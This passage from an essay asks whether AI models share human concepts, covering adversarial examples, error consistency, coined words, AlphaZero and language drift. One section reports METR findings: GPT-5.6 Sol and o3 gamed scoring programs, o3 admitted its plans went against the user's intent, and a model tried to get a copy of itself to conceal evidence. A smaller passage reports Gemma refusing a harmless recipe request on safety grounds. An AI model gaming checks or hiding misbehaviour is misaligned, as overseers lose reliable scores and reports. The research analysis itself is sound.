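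The philosopher Jerry Fodor raised a related problem about internal states, which he called the disjunction problem. Suppose a state in a network becomes active for horses and also for some cows at dusk. If a state stands for whatever reliably causes it, this one stands for "horse or cow at dusk" and is correct every time, although we would like to say that it stands for horses and is in error when a cow activates it. A theory that cannot solve this problem cannot count any activation as an error.

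Measuring how much information the state carries doesn't help. *Use and usability* (2026), a comparison of concepts of representation in several sciences, gives the example of someone wearing prism glasses that flip what she sees. At first she reaches left for things on her right, and it's natural to say that her visual system misrepresents where they are. Yet its states carry as much information about location as anyone else's. The mistake shows up only when she uses that information to reach for something.

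*The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) reviews teleosemantics, a well-known response that ties content to function. On this view, a state stands for whatever it evolved to help the animal respond to. An antelope's lion-detecting state is about lions even if rustling grass usually triggers it, because the state persisted in the species by saving antelopes from lions.

This theory faces an objection from Donald Davidson. If lightning struck a swamp and happened to produce an exact copy of a person, the copy would behave just like the original, but its states would have no content because it would have no evolutionary history. The machine equivalent would be a file of random numbers that happened to match the weights of a trained network. Landau and Keren favour Nicholas Shea's reply that such a system could acquire content by interacting with its surroundings and keeping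 the responses that worked. On this view, learning can give states content as evolution does, so the theory also covers trained networks.

If so, the content of the horse state depends on what happened in training. When the people who labelled the pictures got every cow right, responding to cows never helped, so responding to a cow at dusk is an error. When they mislabelled the dim cows as horses, responding to those cows did help, so the state stands for "horse or cow at dusk" and the response is correct. This theory therefore takes its standard from the training objective, and a machine can meet that standard without being the horse detector its designers wanted. If the training pictures contained no dim cows, the machine's history may not settle what the state stands for.

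Landau and Keren use the disjunction problem to argue against the claim that capable models converge on a single representation of reality. That claim rests on similarity scores, which are based on which inputs each model treats as alike. If two models both respond to cows at dusk as they do to horses, their score rises whether they share a concept that includes cows at dusk or both mistake the cows for horses. This is a sound objection to inferring what models represent from similarity scores.

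Their use of the later calibration results is less convincing. They treat Gröger and colleagues' finding that larger models can score higher by chance as a practical sign of the disjunction problem. Shuffling the data exposes similarity that arises by chance, but it would not expose the correlation in the example of the cows at dusk, which is real and would survive any calibration.

Researchers can also look for errors in a network's internal steps. Suppose they find a short algorithm for deciding whether two shapes are the same, and the network follows it on nearly every input. On one pair of different shapes, the state that normally marks "same" becomes active. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) holds that it's natural to say the network misrepresents the pair, and that this may help explain its wrong answer. But a longer algorithm that lists this pair as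 an exception fits the network perfectly, and under that algorithm the network has made no error. We prefer the short algorithm because it's simpler and because we know the task. We choose plus over quus for the same reasons.

### Patterns that people cannot see

Adversarial images are a practical version of the 68 + 57 problem. Someone changes a photograph of a dog so slightly that people notice nothing, and a classifier labels it "cat". The classifier was trained only on ordinary photographs, and its labels match people's on those but not on the altered one.

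The obvious explanation is that the classifier is broken. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued instead that it uses real patterns that people don't. Let $y$ be 1 for birds and −1 for everything else, and let $f(x)$ be some number calculated from a picture $x$. The feature $f$ is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label, and robust if this remains true after the worst change $\delta$ that an attacker may make:

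$$\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] > 0 \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}\big[\min_{\delta}\, y f(x+\delta)\big] > 0$$

Suppose every bird photograph contains a faint checkerboard with a strength of one brightness step on a scale of 255, and every other photograph contains its reverse. The checkerboard predicts the label perfectly, with $y f(x) = 1$ for every photograph. An attacker who may change each pixel by 8 steps can lower this value to −7, and nobody looking at the picture would notice. The same attack on a bird's outline, with a strength of perhaps 50, would only lower the value to 42.

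To show that such features exist in ordinary data, Ilyas and colleagues altered pictures until a classifier mislabelled them, then trained a new network on the altered pictures with the wrong labels. To a person, the training set looked mislabelled, with dogs labelled "cat", for example. The new network could nevertheless classify ordinary photographs it had not been trained on, so it must have learned something from the alterations that also distinguishes real cats. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical essay on these results, also describes the reverse experiment, in which networks trained on pictures without the fragile features were harder to fool but less accurate on natural images.

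The essay asks whether people would use these features in their own categories if they could see them. Sometimes we probably would. Male and female blue tits look much alike to us but differ in ultraviolet, and ornithologists who measured this difference accepted it as a fact about the birds. We wouldn't accept a pattern produced by the cameras that bird photographers tend to buy as a fact about birds. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) draws roughly this distinction between fragile features that look meaningless alone but are closely connected to the features people use, and those that are accidents of the dataset. A classifier that relies on the first kind may be detecting something about cats that we miss, while the second kind reflects how the photographs happened to be taken or chosen.

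Later work has complicated the 2019 account. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes that the fragile patterns should be called features, because they are of little use to networks that learn without labels. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that some attacks only find weaknesses in one particular set of weights, without using features of the data.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) attributes adversarial examples to limited capacity. Networks pack more features into a layer than it has dimensions, so the features interfere. For example, three features in a two-dimensional layer can point 120 degrees apart, so each overlaps with the others by −0.5. If an attacker weakens two of them by 0.4 each, the reading for the third rises by 0.4, although the third feature itself has not changed. In a large network, tiny changes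 to many unrelated features could add up in the same way. The false reading then corresponds to nothing in the picture, not even a pattern that people overlook.

The evidence for this is still partial because the researchers couldn't control superposition in real networks. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) concludes that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but not necessary. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) connects the two accounts. Training a network on attacks makes it drop its fragile features, which leaves fewer features to pack in, so they interfere less. On a synthetic dataset where the researchers knew which features were fragile, the network dropped exactly those.

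These explanations have different consequences for shared concepts. If a classifier calls an altered dog a cat because it detects a pattern that real cats have, its concept of a cat includes something that ours lacks. If the cause is interference, the classifier has failed to apply whatever concept it has. Both probably happen, and we can't tell which from a wrong label alone.

### Pictures that a network cannot tell apart

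People see no change in the altered image of a dog, but the network responds to it differently. The opposite case is a metamer, an input that differs physically from another but produces the same response in a system. People have metamers too, such as a mixture of red and green light that looks the same as pure yellow light.

Jenelle Feather and colleagues made metamers for networks in a 2023 paper in *Nature Neuroscience*. They recorded a network's activity at one layer in response to a natural picture or sound. They then adjusted noise until it produced nearly the same activity, and checked that the network still gave the original label. People often could not recognise metamers from the later layers. For example, the network could label an image as a bird, as it did the original photograph, when the image looked like static to people.

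This is more direct evidence about concepts than a similarity score, because it shows that a network puts things in a category that people would never put there. But other networks often failed to recognise the metamers too. If machines shared a non-human concept of a bird, a metamer made for one network should have worked on the others, so much of the difference seems to come from the peculiarities of single networks. Designers can reduce the difference by training networks on adversarial images, which made the metamers easier for people to recognise.

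### Counting shared mistakes

Metamers and adversarial images are artificial, and someone has to search for them. A contributor to Edge's *The Last Question* asks why the errors of our best learning algorithms are so different from our own, which is a question about mistakes on pictures that nobody designed to fool a particular system. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, measured the difference with a score called error consistency. It compares how often two observers are both right or both wrong, $c_{\text{obs}}$, with how often this would happen by chance given their accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$:

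$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}, \qquad c_{\text{exp}} = p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

Suppose a person and a classifier each label 80 of 100 pictures correctly. By chance alone, they would both be right or both be wrong on 68. If 12 of their 20 mistakes fall on the same pictures, they are both wrong on 12 and both right on 72, for a total of 84, and $\kappa$ is (0.84 − 0.68)/0.32 = 0.5. If only 4 mistakes coincide, $\kappa$ is 0.

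Geirhos and colleagues tested people and classifiers on pictures that combine the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. Pairs of people had an average consistency of 0.331, while the classifier ResNet-50 had only 0.068 with people. Two of the classifiers, though built quite differently, reached 0.711 with each other. A score on these pictures can also depend on whether the experimenter counts a cat's outline filled with elephant skin as a cat. People nearly always go by shape, and if the experimenter treats shape as the correct answer, a classifier that consistently goes by texture will get almost everything wrong.

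Recent models are much closer to people. Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, gave 45 models 80 black silhouettes, each showing one of 16 kinds of object, and compared their answers with those of ten people from an earlier study. The table covers the people and five of the newest models.

| | Correct | Same as people's commonest answer | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
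| People | 71.9% | – | 0.489 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.5% | 81.2% | 0.589 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.2% | 80.0% | 0.510 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.1% | 83.3% | 0.478 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.7% | 71.3% | 0.389 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.5% | 71.3% | 0.319 |

Of the 45 models, 34 were more accurate than the people, but only four of those were as consistent with people as people were with each other. Error consistency doesn't depend on which wrong answer an observer gives, so calling a bear a dog counts the same as calling it a truck. The middle column helps show whether models give the same wrong answers as people. GPT-5.5 gave the correct answer for 61 silhouettes and people's most common answer for 64, so on at least three it gave the wrong answer that was most common among people.

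The differences between models may be partly noise. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) calculated that the margin of uncertainty spans about 0.2 even with 400 pictures, and the comparison here used 80. It also found that the overall gap between people and machines in earlier studies holds up, but many reported differences between models do not. So we can't conclude from these figures that Anthropic's models became less human between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8. The direction of the differences also varies with the task. *AppCon-Bench* (2026) found that larger models agree with people more than smaller ones do when judging what materials objects are made of.

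Low consistency can also mean that a machine is better at the task. A classifier that made no mistakes would have a consistency of 0 with every fallible person. Some of the gap also comes from differences in the visual detail available to people and machines. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, blurred the test pictures before giving them to an already trained classifier. Its consistency with people rose from 0.28 to 0.37, compared with 0.43 between people, while its accuracy fell from 78 to 72 percent, the same as people's accuracy. The blurred pictures kept roughly as much detail as human vision passes on in 200 milliseconds, the time for which people saw each picture.

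This is stronger evidence for the role of human limits than most of the experiments on reading. It also weakens error consistency as evidence about concepts, because the blur removed more than half of the gap in errors without changing the classifier's weights, and therefore without changing whatever concept of a bird it had.

The human mistakes are also slips. Someone who glimpses a bear for a fifth of a second and calls it a dog would normally correct herself after a longer look. Her standard for "dog" was right, as with the person who forgets to carry the one. To compare standards rather than slips, we would need the final answers that people and machines give when they have as much time and detail as they need.

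### Eleven hours or 270

With software tasks, the dispute is over what counts as success. A scoring program checks the result, and an AI system can sometimes pass this check without doing the work. In June, METR (2026), which tests the abilities of AI systems, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR counts a model as cheating when it raises its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. It detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested on the same kind of software setup.

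METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gives a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 5 to 40. Counting it as success gives over 270 hours. Excluding those attempts gives 71 hours, but with an interval from 13 to 11,400, because several of the most informative long tasks then have no data. METR considers none of these a robust measurement. The model's behaviour is the same in all three calculations, but counting cheating as success rather than failure raises the estimate by a factor of about 24.

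The model may have a different concept of success, one that covers anything the scoring program accepts. Or it may have our concept and not act on it, like the machine that puts bats in the "birds" box for a reward. Some of what OpenAI told METR about the model's behaviour suggests the second explanation. In some incidents, the model tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour, which it would have had little reason to do if it classed the behaviour as legitimate.

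### Asking the model

The best direct evidence comes from an older model, OpenAI's o3. In METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), researchers asked o3 whether one of its own plans, which involved cheating, adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" 10 times out of 10. METR contrasts this with an early program that learned to play a boat-racing game. That program couldn't have recognised that it was cheating, because it had no general knowledge of what the objects in the game stood for or how people meant the game to be played.

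A model's answer to a direct question is imperfect evidence of what guided its plan. The model could have learned from human writing that such plans are called cheating, but not use that knowledge when it works on a task. Even then, it would have the concept and be able to apply it to a new case, but would lack a reason to act on it.

METR also tested whether o3 had misunderstood its instructions, in which case clearer ones should have helped. According to figures that MIRI reproduces, o3 cheated in 16 of 20 runs on one task with the original instructions, and in 19 of 20 when the researchers asked it to use only methods that the task's designer likely intended. The increase could be chance, but cheating didn't fall in these runs. When the researchers presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 still cheated in 14 of 20 runs.

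Training explains this better than a foreign concept of success does. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earns a high score, so a model that sometimes gets one by cheating will learn to cheat. The rates fit this too. In one large set of tasks, METR found cheating in 0.7 percent of runs. It was more than 43 times as common in another set, where o3 could usually see the whole scoring program. A model's concept of success is unlikely to change from one set of tasks to the next, but the opportunity does. (The second set was also harder, and METR ran it with different supporting software, so visibility may not be the only cause.)

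People took the same tests and could earn money for high scores, but METR knows of only one who cheated the way the models did. People had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, which a few did. The difference therefore need not mean that people understand success differently.

However, on some tasks o3 reliably answered that its actions were in line with the user's intention. METR suggests that models may treat some tasks as games in which an unconventional solution is part of the challenge, especially in cybersecurity, where the task already calls for hacking. That would be a disagreement about what the user wanted in a particular case, which also happens between people. The model might also draw the line between a clever solution and a cheat in a different place than people do. A model that was hiding its cheating would also answer this way.

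People don't always know where that line is either. In one task, the instructions allowed only a small set of operations, and models often used others. METR couldn't tell whether the models had learned to break the rule for a higher score or had forgotten it, so it left the task out of its count. METR also warns that it often takes specialist knowledge to tell a clever optimisation from a brittle trick, even when the score can be checked automatically. The 10 answers of "no" concerned a clear case, like asking whether a robin is a bird, so they are weak evidence about borderline cases, where a model's concept of success could differ from ours without anyone noticing.

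## Can people and machines learn each other's terms?

If a machine's concept of success differs from ours in borderline cases, people could try to learn its concept or teach it theirs. These attempts would also test the claim that some concepts are incommensurable. If people learn to apply a machine's concept correctly to new cases, they can translate it by giving it a name. A failed attempt is much weaker evidence, because the teaching may have been poor or too brief.

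Been Kim, a researcher at Google DeepMind, pictures the concepts people have and the concepts machines have as two overlapping circles, H and M. Researchers who look inside AI systems mostly search the overlap, because they look for concepts they already know. A standard example from the part of M outside H is move 37 by the program AlphaGo in the second game of its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol. The move surprised both Lee and the commentators.

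The picture helps locate what a study examined, but it has no obvious place for a concept whose boundary is slightly different for the machine. People also don't all have the same circle. And a surprising move may be the result of deeper search alone, as with chess engines.

### Coining words

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose that people and models should share new words, some for human concepts that models lack and some for machine concepts that people lack. They concede that existing words may be enough to describe any concept at length, so their case for new words rests on convenience, not incommensurability. Someone without the word "house" could describe one every time, but would struggle to build terms like "houseboat" and "courthouse" from that description. A new word also guards against the common mistake of assuming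 that a machine concept matches the human concept it resembles. Researchers at OpenAI found a single unit in a network that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and named it the sentiment neuron. An unfamiliar name would have reminded people that the unit's boundaries might not be those of human sentiment.

To train a word into a model, Hewitt and colleagues use the fact that a language model first converts each word into a list of numbers, its embedding. They add an entry $w$ to the vocabulary and write prompts $x$ that contain it. They pair each prompt with an answer they want, $y_c$, and one they don't, $y_r$. Then they adjust the new embedding $E_w$ until the model favours the first kind of answer:

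$$\min_{E_w}\ \mathbb{E}\,[\mathcal{L}(x, y_c, y_r)]$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is a score that falls as the preference gets stronger. Everything else in the model stays fixed, so the model behaves exactly as before whenever the word is absent.

They tried this on Gemma, a small model from Google. The first word concerned length. When asked to ensure that an answer had 600 to 1,000 words, for example, Gemma never complied. With the new word in place of "ensure", many more answers had the right length. But the rest of the instruction, including the numbers, was in ordinary English both times. Gemma may already have understood the instruction and learned from the new word only to follow it.

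The second word was a request for variety. Gemma had to guess a secret number from 1 to 9. Without the word, it nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so its chance of success was only about 20 percent even after 100 guesses. Ten random guesses succeed 69 percent of the time. With the word in the prompt, Gemma's guesses varied much more and its chance of success rose steeply.

Only the third word conveyed a concept from the machine to people. Gemma scored its own answers out of 5, and the researchers trained a word for "good" on its highest- and lowest-scoring answers. When asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely good in this sense, Gemma gave one in effusive language. When asked for one that was extremely *not* good, a phrase absent from its training, it refused, citing safety. Requests for extremely good answers produced an average score of 3.8, and requests for extremely *not* good answers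 produced an average of 3.2.

A person who types this word can get answers that Gemma rates highly, even if she can't tell which answers those are. She is deferring to the machine, as people would with Cappelen and Dever's "gloobish". From the examples, she can learn only a rough description in old words, such as "enthusiastic, and not a refusal". Among the philosophical remedies, this is closer to bridging than to integration.

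### Asking the model what a word means

A model that has learned a new word can also be asked to define it. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained new words into a later, four-billion-parameter Gemma model, using only examples of how to respond to each word. Asked about a word trained on deliberately wrong answers, Gemma described such answers as lacking completeness, coherence or meaning, although it had never been given a description of them.

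A model can make up a definition, so the researchers tested each one by putting it into the prompt in place of the word. They measured how far this moved the answers from Gemma's usual behaviour towards the training examples. For example, for the word trained on single-sentence answers, Gemma's usual length was 42.9 sentences and the training examples averaged 1.2. The table gives the share of each gap closed by the word, by a long explanation and by Gemma's most common synonym.

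| What the word was for | New word | Long explanation | First synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | −1% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 36% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 23% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 25% |

The long explanations did nearly as well as the words themselves, which suggests that a model can put much of what it has learned from examples into English. But Gemma had help writing the explanations. It answered twelve questions, and a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, turned the answers into a single instruction.

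A matching score also doesn't show that the explanation means the same as the word. The explanation for wrong answers was an instruction for Gemma to reply with random words or characters, misspell things and avoid complete sentences. Such replies are certainly wrong, and they scored even higher than replies to the trained word. But an answer can be wrong without doing any of those things, as in "Sydney is the capital of Australia".

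The synonyms were often odd. In an informal first experiment, Gemma had offered "lack" as a synonym for the word that produced single-sentence answers. When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median length of Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym, because it seems unrelated to people but has a similar effect on two models. (Google makes both, so we can't assume that other companies' models would respond in the same way.)

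The concept here is brevity, which people have. Only the word is strange, as when a machine labels birds "K7". Some of the other odd synonyms look like remains of the starting point, since each new embedding began as a copy of an existing word's. The word for short answers started as "accurate", and Gemma's synonyms for it included "exact" and "precise". The word for frequent use of "like" started as "single", and its synonyms were "solitary", "lone" and "isolated". The failure of these synonyms to convey the trained meaning therefore doesn't show that the meaning was hard to express.

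People had chosen all seven meanings, so the experiment could not show whether a model can explain a concept that people lack. A further test came closer, in which the researchers trained a word for answers to which a stronger Gemini model would assign a higher probability than to a reference answer. With this word in the prompt, 67 percent of Gemma's answers met the condition, compared with 28 percent when the prompt gave five examples instead. We can refer to this property in English as "what Gemini would be more likely to write", but the phrase doesn't help anyone recognise it. The people running the experiment still had to use Gemini to check which answers qualified, even after Gemma had learned to produce them.

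### Lessons from AlphaZero

Chess offers a better test because AlphaZero taught itself the game without seeing human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and the representations that emerged during its training. Human data might explain such agreement in language models, but it can't explain it here, although AlphaZero did share the rules and aim of the game with human players.

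Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people don't have and tried to teach them to some of the best players in the world. They treat a concept as a unit of knowledge that a vector $v$ in the network's internal activity can represent. To find one, they compared a line of play that AlphaZero preferred with a worse line from the same search, and solved

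$$\min_v \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v^\top z_t^{+} \ge v^\top z_t^{-} \quad \text{for all } t \le T$$

where $z_t^{+}$ and $z_t^{-}$ are the network's activity $t$ moves into the better and the worse line. The condition requires the concept to be at least as strongly present throughout the better line. Minimising the sum of the absolute entries of $v$ sets most of them to zero, which removes irrelevant information. (A vector of zeros would meet the condition as written, so a working version also has to exclude that.)

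The researchers focused on positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move. For each candidate concept, they then collected other positions in which the concept's vector separated the better line from the worse, and used these as teaching examples.

Schut and colleagues kept only concepts that another network could learn. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version less than 20 percent of the time on a concept's examples. They trained it on some of these examples and tested it on the rest. Students trained this way improved faster than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. After 50 passes through a small set of examples, they reached a level that would otherwise have taken between 10,000 and 250,000 rounds of training by self-play. This stage removed 97.6 percent of the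 candidate concepts, but Schut and colleagues attribute that figure to the 20 percent rule for choosing a student, so it isn't the share of concepts that no student could learn.

The other filter was for novelty. The researchers tried to rebuild each vector from patterns in AlphaZero's activity, once using its own games and once using grandmasters' games. They kept the vector only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better reconstruction. This removed 27.1 percent of the remaining vectors, and less than 2 percent of the original candidates survived both filters. Even these may not be new to people, because the score depends on how AlphaZero represents human games, and a grandmaster might know an idea well but rarely get to play it.

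Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part. Each first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
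| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25 to 47 percent. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which seems too small. Given those results, the standard error across concepts must be at least 0.32. The gain may still be more than luck, but the evidence for it is weaker than the published standard error implies.

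A player could also improve without learning the concepts, by starting to look for stranger moves in general after seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions. The researchers mention this possibility but doubt that it matters much, because players at this level already look for unobvious moves. A comparison group that studied random AlphaZero positions would have helped to settle the matter, as it did for the networks, but there are few other world champions to recruit.

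The puzzles for one concept show what the grandmaster had to learn. In one, the grandmaster developed a bishop to its natural square. AlphaZero first moves the bishop two squares further, which provokes Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreats it to the square the grandmaster chose. The pawn's advance has weakened Black's king, so White can later sacrifice the queen and come out ahead. In another puzzle, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move that prepares an unusual pawn sacrifice. Each plan makes sense in ordinary chess terms, but it is hard to explain why they belong together, and Schut's team admits that the exact connection may not be clear. The grandmaster at first solved none of the four puzzles for this concept. After studying the solutions, the grandmaster solved two of four new ones.

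So at least one person may have begun to learn a concept that nobody has defined. Children learn words in much the same way, and a long explanation is not the only way to learn a machine's concepts. Much of what is new here also seems to be when to apply ideas that players already have. The researchers suggest that AlphaZero follows rules such as keeping the more valuable pieces less strictly than people do.

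We can't tell from the study how many of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn. The search covered only concepts that a single sparse vector can represent, and those that a student network failed to learn from examples were then dropped. Any incommensurable concept would probably have been filtered out before a grandmaster saw it. If limits on computation make some concepts usable only by the stronger side, this method would tend to miss those too. The grandmasters were also in the top 0.004 percent of internationally ranked players. Most people would have to take their word for what the concepts are, as they take physicists' word for what quarks are.

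### Models that drift away from human language

Some researchers are trying to bring machine concepts into human language, but training may be moving models' language away from ours, a change called language drift. Developers now often use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model writes out its reasoning, gives an answer, and earns a reward if the answer is correct, regardless of how the reasoning reads. In an extreme example of drift, METR found fragments such as "Ear illusions" in the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5.

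Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, define the drift of a model $\pi$ as

$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P^{\mathrm{HL}}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x)\big)\right]$$

where $x$ is a prompt and $P^{\mathrm{HL}}$ gives the probability that people would write each possible combination of reasoning and answer. The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average number of extra bits needed to record what people write when using the model's probabilities instead of the true ones.

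This definition covers both strange language and language that a reader would find normal. Suppose people write "the total is" half the time and "that makes" the other half. A model that writes "the total is" 99 percent of the time has drifted by 2.3 bits. At 99.99 percent the drift is 5.6 bits, and if the model never writes "that makes", the drift is infinite.

Sullivan and Koller prove that reinforcement learning of this kind sets no upper limit on drift, because the reasoning can change in any way as long as the answers get no worse. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate written examples, does set a limit, because straying too far from the examples would increase the model's error. They note that the first result shows only that unlimited drift is possible.

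Their most striking theorem is that limiting drift always limits reward. If $\mathcal{B}(\epsilon)$ is the set of models with drift of at most $\epsilon$, and $\mathcal{R}(\pi)$ is a model's expected reward, then for every $\epsilon$ there is a larger $\delta$ such that

$$\max_{\pi \in \mathcal{B}(\delta)} \mathcal{R}(\pi) > \max_{\pi \in \mathcal{B}(\epsilon)} \mathcal{R}(\pi).$$

The theorem assumes that the vocabulary and the length of texts are finite and that reward depends only on the final answer. It also assumes that people give every possible combination of reasoning and answer some probability, including the wrong ones. The result depends mostly on this last assumption. The best possible model always gives the answer most likely to be correct. People sometimes give other answers, so the model assigns zero probability to things that people write, and its drift is infinite.

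A simple calculation shows how little drift this may involve. Suppose people answer 68 + 57 with 125 in 99 cases out of 100 and with 115 in the other, when they forget to carry the one. A model writes out its working exactly as people do but makes this slip only once in a million times. Its drift is 0.12 bits. At one slip in a trillion the drift is 0.32 bits, and only a model that never slips has infinite drift. The model can therefore get nearly all the available reward with very little drift, none of which affects how its reasoning reads.

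Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift in their theorem can come entirely from the answers, but argue that the meaning of the reasoning still changes when a task is too hard for most people. In their view, if a model keeps writing the faulty reasoning that people would write but follows it with correct answers, the reasoning must have come to mean something else. The meaning may have changed, but the model might also ignore its written reasoning, or write the sound argument that only one person in a thousand would find. Writing that argument counts as drift under the formal definition, even though anyone who can follow a good proof could read it.

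They also grant that the theorem doesn't establish how much drift a useful level of reward requires, so it can't support their conclusion that developers must accept more and more drift to keep improving models. The best evidence that limiting drift can reduce performance comes from training at DeepSeek. When the company penalised its R1-Zero model for mixing English and Chinese in its reasoning, the reasoning became easier to read but performance got worse.

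### What small models did

Sullivan and Koller also measured drift, but their measurement doesn't test this theorem. They trained each of three small models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, five times with reinforcement learning and five times with supervised fine-tuning. Nobody can calculate $P^{\mathrm{HL}}$, so they used legibility as a substitute. They cut off each piece of reasoning at ten points, from 0 to 90 percent of its length. Three other small language models then tried to guess the final answer from the partial reasoning, without seeing the problem.

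In the table, a negative number means that reasoning was less legible after reinforcement learning than after fine-tuning. The numbers are areas between two curves that plot legibility against the amount of reasoning shown. The last column compares versions of each model with similar accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy, reinforcement learning | Accuracy, fine-tuning | Legibility difference, best versions | Legibility difference, similar accuracy |
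|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 23% | 32% | −0.24 | −0.28 |
| Gemma | 12% | 24% | −0.17 | −0.18 |
| Qwen | 79% | 63% | 0.02 | 0.01 |

Reinforcement learning made Llama's and Gemma's reasoning less legible but had almost no effect on Qwen's. The proposed explanation is that reasoning becomes less legible when a model has to discover new behaviour. Qwen could already solve many of the problems, and about two thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop after its first answer. Llama and Gemma had more to learn. This explanation is plausible, but Qwen is the only example of a model with little to learn, and it differs from the others in many other ways.

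The measure has weaknesses too. No people took part, so the experiment doesn't establish that people would find the reasoning harder to follow. A text that reaches its decisive calculation late will score badly, even if every sentence is clear. The fine-tuned models had learned to imitate the worked solutions supplied with the problems, and the familiar style of those solutions may have helped the readers.

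In a second test, models trained in the same way read each other's reasoning. Llama and Gemma models were worse at this after reinforcement learning than after fine-tuning, while Qwen models were better. If Llama and Gemma had discovered concepts needed for the tasks, separate runs should have found the same ones and perhaps learned to express them in similar ways. Their results fit better with patterns specific to each run, like the images that one network recognised as birds and others did not.

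### New notation or new concepts?

A model that writes strangely may only be using a new notation, which a reader with the right key can decode. Sullivan and Koller give an example of the style that users of Anthropic's Claude models call "Claudish": "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land." This means that only owners can merge. Someone who reads both English and Chinese can follow reasoning that switches between them, and Sullivan and Koller doubt whether such switching counts as real drift.

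According to Sullivan and Koller, Jose found in 2025 that removing the unreadable parts of models' reasoning considerably reduced their performance. The unreadable text therefore helps the model, but shorthand for familiar concepts would help just as much. To find out whether the model had a new concept, a researcher could replace each odd expression with a plain-English version, as in the experiments with coined words. If the model performed as well as it did with the original text, the odd expressions would differ from English only in notation. If it performed worse, the translation might be bad, or the model might have a concept that English can express only at great length.

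Sullivan and Koller's clearest example of a change in meaning comes from a problem about a man who takes his dog to a groomer. The grooming costs $100, with a 30 percent discount for new customers. After reinforcement learning, a Llama model wrote that "the cost of the dog is $100", subtracted the discount, and concluded that the grooming cost $70. They say that the model confused the cost of the dog with the cost of the grooming, and they count this as drift in what its words refer to. But the model may have meant what "the cost of the dog" ordinarily means and misread the problem, which would not be surprising, since it gets three quarters of such problems wrong. Or it may have used the phrase loosely for what the man spends on his dog that day, as a person might. Davidson's example of a sailor who calls a ketch a yawl raises the same difficulty. In both cases, we can't tell from a single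 sentence whether the speaker is using a word with an unusual meaning or has a false belief.

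## Does alignment need shared meaning?

Someone who stands in a bike lane may not know what the painted lines mean. An observer who assumes she does might conclude that she wants to be hit by a bicycle. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) uses this example to argue that an AI system can watch people accurately and still learn the wrong values. The paper calls for concept alignment, which is agreement between a person and an AI system on the concepts that describe a situation, as distinct from agreement on values.

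*Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) gives a second example. Young children believe that a tall, thin glass holds more juice than a short, wide one, even after they watch someone pour the same amount into both. A child with the short glass may therefore object to an equal split. She may care about fairness as much as the adult who poured the juice, but an observer who assumed she understood volume would conclude she wanted more than her share.

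### Alice and the bakery

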